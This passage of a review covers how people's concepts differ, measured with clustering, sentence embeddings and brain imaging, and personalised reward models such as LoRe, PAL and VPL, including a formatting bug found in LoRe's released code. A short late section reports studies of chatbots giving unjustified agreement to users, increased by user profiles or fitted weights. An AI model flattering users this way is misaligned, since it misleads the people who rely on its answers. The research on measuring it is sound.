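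Nief and colleagues then switched the difference on and off for individual tokens. Adding it only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while adding it everywhere except at that word produced very little. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that the signal in the training data was also concentrated in certain tokens, those where the teacher and student would have made different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training eliminated the effect.

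## How far people's concepts differ, measured with embeddings

Researchers can subtract one model's weights from another's, but they have to infer a person's concepts from that person's answers. They also have to decide how different two people's answers must be to count as different concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, estimated that the concepts behind even common nouns each have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants in the population.

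In the study, 1,799 people recruited online each judged one animal or one US politician. Someone assigned the penguin answered 36 questions, such as whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, covering every pair of the nine other animals. Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases.

### When two people count as having the same concept

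Marti and colleagues treat two people as having the same concept if their answers differ no more than one person's do when the questions are repeated. They sort people into groups with a clustering model, assuming that two members of a group agree on any given question with probability 0.88. Two people with the same concept would therefore differ on about four of the 36 questions.

The model infers the number of groups from people's answers. Before using the answers, it assumes that each new person will probably join an existing group, more likely a large one than a small one. The hundredth person, for example, has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a new group. The model then gives more weight to groupings whose members answered alike. With up to about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. The ranges were similar when Marti and colleagues instead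 started by treating every possible grouping as equally likely, so the initial preference for few groups had little influence.

To estimate how many variants exist beyond the sample, Marti and colleagues used a formula that ecologists use to count unseen species. In its basic form, it adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups found, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If the sample contains ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is 10 + 16/4 = 14. Four more people whose unusual answers each formed a new group would raise the number of groups to 14 and the estimate to 14 + 64/4 = 30. A few careless participants could therefore inflate the estimate considerably, and the study excluded nobody.

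The result also depends on the 88 per cent standard. People answered both versions of a question in one session, so they may have remembered their first answer. If they would agree with themselves less often a month later, the standard is too strict and the model splits people who have the same concept. However, more questions would reveal finer differences, which is why Marti and colleagues consider their estimate conservative. "Ten to thirty" is therefore the number of groups these questions can separate at this level of consistency.

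A second experiment supports the claim that there is more than one group. Another 1,000 people answered 105 yes/no questions about each of two animals or politicians, such as whether a finch is smart. The model found 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Some of that disagreement may be about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals.

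The number of variants of a concept is a poor guide to how often two people share one. If 80 per cent of people had the same variant and the rest had 29 others, two random people would share the common one 64 per cent of the time. With ten equally common variants, two people would share one only 10 per cent of the time. Marti and colleagues estimated the chance at 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Kidd, the senior researcher, put it at around 12 per cent for penguins, slightly below the published range for animals. The article points out that this does not mean people confuse penguins with other birds.

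Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They typically expected about two thirds to agree, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80 per cent. This comparison uses the answers directly, so it does not depend on how the model defines a concept.

### Sharedness and idiosyncrasy

Researchers can measure how far apart people's concepts are without deciding where one concept ends and another begins. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine concepts in their own words, in 100 to 150 characters each. They removed the opening words, such as "A plant is", and passed the rest through a sentence encoder, a network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The encoder turned each definition into a vector of 768 numbers, called a sentence embedding.

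The distance between two people's definitions of a concept is (1 − cosine similarity)/2. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. Durstewitz and Buehler model the distance between persons i and j as

δ(i,j) = α + a(i) + a(j) + ε(i,j).

Here α is the average distance, a(i) measures how far person i tends to be from everyone else, and ε(i,j) is whatever is particular to the pair. Sharedness is 1 − α. Idiosyncrasy is the share of the variance in distances that comes from the two person terms:

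I = 2τ² / (2τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance of a and σ² is the variance of ε.

Suppose Ann's and Ben's definitions are 0.10 apart, and Cleo's is 0.25 from each. The average distance is 0.20, so sharedness is 0.80. Person terms of −0.05 for Ann, −0.05 for Ben and 0.10 for Cleo reproduce all three distances exactly. For example, the distance between Ann and Cleo is 0.20 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25. The distances vary only because Cleo is far from both the others. With only three people, such terms can always fit the distances perfectly, so estimating idiosyncrasy requires a larger group.

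Now suppose a fourth person, Dan, is 0.10 from Cleo and 0.25 from Ann and Ben. The average distance is still 0.20, but each person now has the same average distance from the others. All four person terms and idiosyncrasy are therefore zero, even though Ann and Ben clearly share one concept and Cleo and Dan share another. A high idiosyncrasy score means that some people are far from nearly everyone, but the score can't detect the groups that Marti and colleagues looked for.

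The table shows the sharedness of each concept.

| Domain | General | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Plant, 0.787 | Flower, 0.814 | Rose, 0.846 |
| Artefacts | Clothing, 0.809 | Jacket, 0.847 | Blazer, 0.833 |
| Social | Game, 0.789 | Board game, 0.815 | Chess, 0.822 |

These values look high partly because of the scale. Two people's definitions of a rose had an average cosine similarity of 0.692, which the table rescales to 0.846. A definition of a rose and a definition of a jacket had an average similarity of 0.330, which would be 0.665 on the same scale. The useful range for roses therefore starts at about 0.67 instead of zero.

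More specific concepts were usually more shared, except for jacket and blazer. Durstewitz and Buehler had expected sharing to peak at the intermediate level, based on earlier research. They found no sign that natural concepts are more shared than artefacts or social concepts. The table has only one concept in each cell, and 60 per cent of the sample were students, so these results can't establish a general rule.

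Idiosyncrasy ranged from 0.646 for games to 0.725 for jackets. Durstewitz and Buehler take this as support for the view that people have stable personal representations, but the score can't show stability, because each person defined each concept only once. The decomposition from the first section helps to explain why. Write each definition's vector as v(i) = m + r(i), where m is the average vector and r(i) is the individual remainder. The dot product of two definitions is then

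v(i)·v(j) = |m|² + m·r(i) + m·r(j) + r(i)·r(j).

The terms m·r(i) and m·r(j) correspond to the person terms, so a person is distinctive in this model if their definition differs from the typical one. Idiosyncrasy would also be above zero if one person wrote 125 definitions of a jacket on different days, because some would be more typical than others. To measure stable differences between people, researchers would need several definitions from each person.

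### Predicting what people choose

Durstewitz and Buehler also tested whether a person's definition of a concept predicts how they use it. For each concept, participants twice chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding. For "plant", one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. Durstewitz and Buehler predicted that participants would choose the description whose embedding was closer to that of their own definition.

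The predictions were correct 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When participants saw the same question again, they repeated their choice 89.3 per cent of the time, which serves as a ceiling for the predictions. Durstewitz and Buehler note that this ceiling may be too high, because participants could remember their first choice.

Most of the success came from what people have in common. Another participant's definition predicted a person's choices with 60.6 per cent accuracy, and using the person's own definition added only 2.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 4.0). Some descriptions were so much more popular than others that always choosing the more popular one would have been right 71.9 per cent of the time, according to the published counts, although that method requires knowing the choices in advance. The test is therefore evidence that the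 definitions contain a small individual signal, but they predict choices poorly overall.

### What a shared encoder can hide or add

An encoder learns from text written by many people and represents a phrase by the meaning it usually has in that text. If a botanist and a child both define a plant as "a living thing that grows in soil", the encoder gives their definitions identical vectors, whatever else the botanist knows. It can't recover differences that people don't put into words, and it may also miss unusual meanings that people attach to common words.

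The opposite error is to treat style as meaning. Two people with the same concept of a jacket could define it as "something warm you put on over a shirt" and "an outer garment for the upper body". The vectors for these definitions can differ, much as the content codes of some speech codecs still contain information about the speaker's voice. About 81 per cent of the participants were not native speakers of English, so differences in vocabulary could also affect the vectors. Durstewitz and Buehler required a high level of English, corrected spelling and limited the length of the definitions, but acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of wording. One test is whether a classifier can match a person's definition of chess with their definition of a rose. Success would suggest that the vectors reflect personal style, though it could also reflect a personal way of thinking.

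The researchers also excluded 13 definitions, most of them incomprehensible or off topic. One described plants as boring and hard to remember to water, and they excluded it because it consisted mainly of feelings. But such feelings may be part of how one person's concept differs from another's.

Repeating the analysis with two other encoders gave similar overall results. For each concept, the rank correlation between the original distances and the new ones was between 0.74 and 0.84, and overall prediction accuracy was 63.3 per cent with one encoder and 61.1 per cent with the other. Accuracy on individual questions varied more between encoders. When people chose between a blazer for a board meeting and one for a garden party, accuracy was 72.4 per cent with the main encoder, 76.7 per cent with the larger alternative and 27.6 per cent with the smaller one, although the definitions and choices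 were the same.

Different encoders give similar results, so the main findings are unlikely to come from a quirk of one network, but the encoders may share biases. Durstewitz and Buehler note that such encoders learn mostly from English and Western web text. The encoders may also represent subjects that are common in their training text in finer detail, so equal embedding distances for roses and for chess need not mean equal differences in meaning.

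The method also works with other kinds of response. In a second paper, *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) applies it to free associations, the words that come to mind when someone reads a cue word. Large collections of these associations already cover thousands of cue words. But isolated words leave out how a concept's properties relate to each other, which a full definition can express.

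### Person-specific patterns in the brain

Brain imaging avoids the problem that people phrase definitions differently. Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant (2025), in *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, recorded the brain activity of 24 people listening to the same stories. For each person, they fitted models that predict activity at each brain location from the meanings of the words. The fitted weights show which concepts each location responds to. *Open reviews* (2025) describes these weights as a way to "fingerprint" individuals from about two hours of listening.

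The weights differed systematically between people, most strongly in regions that represent social information. Durstewitz and Buehler report that, in this study, person-specific patterns explained over 30 per cent of the variance within a participant but less than 2 per cent in others. The 30 per cent is the more informative number, because a pattern meant to capture what distinguishes one person should explain little in anyone else. Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect each person's beliefs and experiences, since the social regions are thought to combine these with information from the senses. The recordings alone can't establish where the differences come from.

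Comparing recording sessions gives more direct evidence of stability. In *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, classifiers trained to recognise visual categories from a person's brain activity were 65.5 per cent accurate on the same person in a later session, and 42.2 per cent accurate when trained on other people's data. But the researchers matched locations between brains by position, which makes two people look more different than they are if they represent a category in the same way at slightly different places. Comparing two networks neuron by neuron has the same problem.

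Researchers disagree about whether abstract words like "fairness" differ more between people's brains than concrete words like "penguin". Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared 90 words across 20 adults and found that individual differences increase as words become more abstract. Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, report that brain responses differ less between people as words become more abstract. *Neural representations of concrete concepts enable identification of individuals* reports that responses to concrete words are distinctive enough to identify individual story listeners.

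### A few recurring ways to organise the same things

Individual differences may follow a small number of patterns. Colón and Rogers (2025), in *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, tested this with generated images that varied in five attributes. The faces, for example, varied in age, gender, race, location and time of day. Participants repeatedly chose which of two images was more like a third. The researchers used up to 500 choices per person to compute a map for each participant, with images closer together if that person treated them as similar. They then aligned the maps by rotating, reflecting and scaling them, and grouped people with similar maps.

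The 41 people who judged faces fell into three groups, while the 39 who judged places and the 47 who judged objects fell into two groups each. A classifier could predict race, gender and age almost perfectly from the map of one face group, but location and time of day only slightly better than chance. It could predict location, time of day and race from another group's map, but not age or gender.

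The two object groups barely differed in the attributes they used, so the evidence for separate patterns is weaker for objects. Colón and Rogers chose the number of groups using a score that compares each person's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. This score requires at least two groups, so it could not have shown that everyone belongs to a single group.

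The two or three patterns that Colón and Rogers found are compatible with the 5 to 13 groups that Marti and colleagues found for animals. Colón and Rogers looked for the clearest broad division among about 40 people, whereas Marti and colleagues separated people whenever their answers differed by more than a single person's answers vary. The face results also suggest a compact way to describe individuals. If people use the same attributes but weight them differently, a model can store the attributes once and the weights separately for each person, as the reward models in the next section do.

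### Why people still understand each other

Large differences between people's concepts seem hard to reconcile with how well people usually understand each other, which is where Wentworth and Lorell start in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. A child often learns a word from one or a few examples. If the child had to consider every possible way of sorting million-bit images into those that fit the word and those that don't, identifying the right one would take about 2^1,000,000 bits of information. The child must therefore already have a short list of likely meanings, and speakers must have similar lists.

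Wentworth and Lorell propose that learners find these candidates by clustering what they observe. Suppose that Alice and Bob each sort animals into clusters. Their clusters will match if three conditions hold:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about new animals.
- Within a cluster, the features are independent, so that once Alice knows an animal is a penguin, its weight tells her nothing more about its beak.
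- Each can still identify the cluster with high confidence when any one feature is missing.

Under these conditions, knowing Alice's label for an animal is enough to work out Bob's, and they can use the same word for it. If the last two conditions hold only approximately, the labels still match approximately. The researchers have not shown this for the first condition.

The idea was tested by running the same clustering algorithm twice, from different starting points, on a standard collection of about 150 iris flowers, each described by four measurements. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information per flower. Knowing the label from one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the label from the other, so the two clusterings largely matched.

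That is a favourable test, because both runs used the same flowers, measurements and algorithm. People have different experiences and, as Colón and Rogers found, can weight the same attributes differently. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes both learners use equivalent features, and that cluster labels are far too simple to represent the meanings of most words. Their argument shows how people could form matching concepts without discussing them, but not how closely people's concepts match in practice.

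Durstewitz and Buehler's data also show that people's concepts overlap substantially. Even without the opening words, different people's definitions of a rose were more similar to each other (0.692) than to definitions of a flower (0.596) or a jacket (0.330). People can thus agree on which things a word covers and still organise their knowledge of those things differently. For example, a breeder and someone who fears dogs can both pick out the dogs in a park, even if one groups dogs with wolves and the other does not.

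In many conversations, people only need to agree on what a word refers to. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concept, and that giving the same answers on a test does not prove that their concepts are identical. People can therefore communicate successfully despite the differences that Marti and colleagues measured. Misunderstandings become more likely when a conversation depends on a property that people judge differently, such as whether a dog is safe to approach. Because people overestimate how many others agree with them, they may not notice that a difference in their concepts caused the misunderstanding.

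## Reward models with shared features and separate weights for each user

Two people can notice the same properties in a chatbot's responses and still disagree about which is better, because one values brevity and the other detail. Developers usually ignore such differences when they train a reward model, a network that scores how good a response is. They ask many people to choose between two responses to the same prompt, fit one reward model to all the choices, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Some newer methods instead learn a set of features from everyone's choices and fit a few weights for each user.

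### What one reward model does with disagreement

The Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into predicted choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds

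log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

to the loss. This is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every reward would change nothing.

Suppose response A is brief, with features (1, 0), and response B is detailed, with features (0, 1). User 1's weights are (2, 0) and user 2's are (0, 2). For user 1, A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 0, so user 1 prefers A with probability 0.88. For user 2 the rewards are reversed, so user 2 prefers A with probability 0.12.

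A pooled model has only one reward difference for this pair. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of all choices that went to A. With equal numbers of comparisons from both users, that share is 0.50, which is wrong for each of them. Collecting more comparisons would not help. The model makes the same prediction for two people with firm, opposite tastes as for two people who don't care. Encoding each choice takes an average of 1 bit with the pooled model and 0.53 bits with the right model for each user.

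If 80 per cent of users resemble user 1, the pooled probability rises to 0.73. A chatbot trained on this reward would learn to give everyone brief answers, including the 20 per cent who would choose them only 12 per cent of the time.

### A few weights for each user

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the reward of response y to prompt x for user u as a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · R(x, y), with R(x, y) = M e(x, y).

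Here e(x, y) is a vector of 4,096 numbers that a frozen, pretrained reward model computes for the prompt and response. The matrix M turns this vector into a short list of features, and w_u contains the user's weights. LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) fits M and all the users' weights together with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each user's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1.

With 10 features and 1,000 users, this method stores 10 × 4,096 + 10 × 1,000 = 50,960 numbers. A separate vector of 4,096 weights for each user would take about 4.1 million. As with low-rank weight differences, the large part is stored only once.

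For a new user, LoRe keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. We can double the features in the example so that the weights sum to 1. A is then (2, 0), B is (0, 2), and the two users have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose a new user sees four such pairs and chooses the brief response three times. With weights (w, 1 − w), the reward difference is 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2. The best fit predicts a probability of 0.75 for the brief response, which requires a difference of log 3, or 1.10, so w = 0.77. A fifth choice would move w to 0.85 if the user chose the brief response again and to 0.60 if not. Estimates from so few comparisons are unstable, but they would be far worse if there were 4,096 weights to fit.

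### Prototypes and inferred user vectors

In *PAL*, an earlier design, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) assume that each person has an ideal point in a space of responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. The model learns a few prototype points from everyone's data, and each user's ideal point is a weighted average of them. If one prototype prefers answers of length 0 and another answers of length 10, a user with weights 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 3. This user prefers length 4 to both length 9 and length 1. A weighted sum with length as its only feature can't represent a preference for answers of moderate length, because it always favours either longer or shorter answers. PAL can place a user between several prototypes, whereas a codebook would assign each user to the nearest one. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues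 note that this version is a special case of their weighted sum.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that maps a few of a person's comparisons to a probability distribution over user vectors. The reward model takes a vector drawn from this distribution as an additional input. The training objective favours accurate predictions of the person's choices and penalises distributions that move far from a starting distribution shared by all users. The encoder infers a new user's vector directly, without further fitting. The width of the distribution also indicates how uncertain the model is about the user, so the system can ask the user to compare the most informative pairs.

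*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps shared reward features and infers a distribution for each user's weights. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a common starting point for the weights so that they can be adapted to a new user in one or a few training steps.

### LoRe's results and a formatting error

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets:

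- PersonalLLM has simulated users, each a random mixture of ten existing reward models. There were 1,000 users in training with 45 comparisons each, and 1,000 new users with nine each.
- Reddit TL;DR contains human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. There were 20 annotators in training with 150 comparisons each, and 20 new ones with 50 each.
- PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses by people from 75 countries. There were 643 people in each group, with fewer than four comparisons each on average.

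The table shows the percentage of further choices predicted correctly, first for users seen in training and then for new users. VPL is variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues.

| Dataset | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.3 / 86.4 | 86.4 / 86.5 | 85.0 / 86.5 | 94.3 / 93.3 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 63.2 / 64.3 | 63.4 / 62.7 | 64.4 / 63.8 | 66.2 / 66.7 |
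| PRISM | 64.0 / 61.0 | 64.6 / 58.2 | 70.8 / 59.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 |

LoRe suits the PersonalLLM users because each one's reward was constructed as a weighted sum of ten shared rewards. When Bose and colleagues made these users more alike, LoRe's overall lead over the pooled model shrank from 7.4 to 2.8 percentage points. The lead was 2 to 3 points for the human annotators of TL;DR. The 10-point lead for new users on PRISM is therefore surprising, given how few comparisons each person provided.

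Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the model saw brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected responses. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. When the researchers corrected the format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the pretrained reward model's.

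They do not name the dataset for these two figures, and 98 per cent matches none of the results in the table. But they report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the error affected the published accuracies. It is unclear which rows it affected and by how much, so the table is weak evidence that personal weights help.

### Measuring the personal part by itself

Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a shared part and an individual remainder:

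w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward model for everyone, and the resulting loss of accuracy measures what the personal parts contribute. The full model was fitted to 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices from five countries, typically with 225 comparisons each. It predicted new choices with about 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for the pretrained reward model. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so essentially all of the improvement came from the shared part. The result was the same for people with more than 250 comparisons, and the personal parts did not help on PRISM either.

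LoRe did worse than the pretrained model on the corrected data. It predicted 99.5 per cent of the training choices but only 61 per cent of new ones, so it had mostly memorised individual answers.

Fitting weights for new users didn't improve accuracy. For 60 people whom Eldagla and colleagues had left out of training, the shared reward was 66.6 per cent accurate. Adding personal weights lowered this to 65.4 per cent when they were fitted to five comparisons and 66.1 per cent when they were fitted to 50.

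To check that the method can find personal tastes when they exist, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 users with known, often conflicting preferences. Each user's own reward was 91 per cent accurate, compared with 52 per cent for a single reward for everyone. They also altered the vectors of real PRISM responses to imitate two groups with opposite tastes. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method would therefore probably have found strong, simple disagreements in the original data. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it could still have missed weaker disagreements, or ones that the pretrained model's vectors don't represent as a direction.

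The shared features have no fixed meaning in this version, for the same reason as the coordinates of the word vectors in the first section. Only the combined direction for a user can be interpreted, and only with care. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared reward separately to two halves of a larger group, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for new pairs correlated at 0.92.

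### How much disagreement the datasets contain

Personal weights can help only if people disagree consistently. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement in three datasets. The last column shows how often each user's choice matched the majority's, from the lowest rate to the highest.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | Match with majority |
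|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated, with opposite tastes | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Five human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

How consistent each person's choices are limits how much personalisation can improve on a pooled model. Dong and colleagues expect people to repeat their own choices at most 90 per cent of the time, close to the rate Marti and colleagues measured. If so, personalisation on TL;DR could add at most 3 to 9 points to the accuracy of predicting the majority's choice. The pooled model in LoRe's tests was only about 64 per cent accurate on this dataset, although those tests used a larger set of annotators. Most of its errors are therefore probably about preferences that people share, which fits the finding that all the improvement on Community Alignment came from a better shared reward.

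Large gains from personalisation occur mainly on datasets designed to contain disagreement between users. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style. *CoPL* (2025) uses UltraFeedback-P, whose creators formed groups that prioritise different qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness.

Low disagreement in human data may partly reflect how researchers collect the data. Chen and colleagues argue that rigid instructions to annotators remove differences that people would otherwise express. If everyone has to judge whether a summary is accurate and complete, personal taste has little influence on the choice. The TL;DR results are therefore weak evidence of how much people would disagree about advice, humour or politics.

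### Tastes that the shared features miss

No choice of weights can represent a user whose taste depends on something outside the shared features. Suppose a third user cares only about humour. Two brief answers, one of them funny, have the same features (1, 0), so the model gives each a 0.50 probability of being chosen, whatever its weights, even if this user would choose the funny one 88 per cent of the time. If most funny answers in this user's comparisons were also brief, the fitted weights would favour brevity, and the model would recommend brief answers even if they weren't funny.

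LoRe also can't represent some tastes because it doesn't allow negative weights. If the only feature is detail, every user's reward increases with detail, even for someone who dislikes it. In the simulation by Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe with one feature was 51 per cent accurate, about the same as guessing, while their version with negative weights reached 89 per cent. LoRe caught up when it had two features, since the second can be the opposite of the first, but this uses up a feature.

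The shared features are most likely to leave out rare tastes, because rare tastes contribute little to the total loss used to learn the features. Small codebooks lose rare patterns for the same reason. Dong and colleagues observed a related problem with one simulated user, who agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. The pooled model failed to represent this user, but a reward model trained only on this user's choices succeeded. A personalised model that also learned from everyone else had the best average accuracy but only partly succeeded for this user.

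Average accuracy can hide such failures, so *PAFO* (2026), a method for making personalised reward models fairer, separates out a minority group. In one test, this group is the 15 per cent of users whose preferences other users share least.

### Flattery, safety and private traits

If a user tends to choose responses that agree with them, the weights fitted to that user will favour agreement, including with the user's mistakes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how common this tendency is in three datasets of human choices. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was justified, but for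 invalid claims about morals or relationships it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

These averages suggest that users generally do not strongly prefer flattery. Some users could still strongly prefer it, and a personal weight would have the most effect for them.

The closest test of personalisation used descriptions of users instead of fitted weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of a simulated user before a message designed to invite unjustified agreement. Across 14 language models, the profile increased such agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a profile of a different person made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in GPT-5.1.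 A profile gives the chatbot information about the user's beliefs, whereas reward weights change which responses score highest, so the effect of fitted weights may differ in size.

Fitting individual preferences can also weaken other abilities of a reward model. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a separate reward model for each user, starting from one that scored well on tests of safety and reasoning. Scores on these tests fell by up to 20 per cent with the simulated users of P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM but stayed stable with TL;DR. A method that fits only a few weights may weaken these abilities less, because it changes much less of the model.

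A user's weights may also reveal private traits, such as political views, if people with those traits prefer different responses. The evidence so far comes from related systems. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites studies in which the vectors that recommender systems store for their users leaked private attributes. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) adds that a system's recommendations and explanations can reveal what it has inferred about someone, so outsiders may not need the stored vectors.

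If a user's weights don't help to predict their new choices, the weights probably reveal little about the user's general traits, but they can still expose past answers. On Community Alignment, LoRe's features and weights together reproduced 99.5 per cent of the choices in the training data, so anyone who had both could work out how a particular user had answered almost every question.
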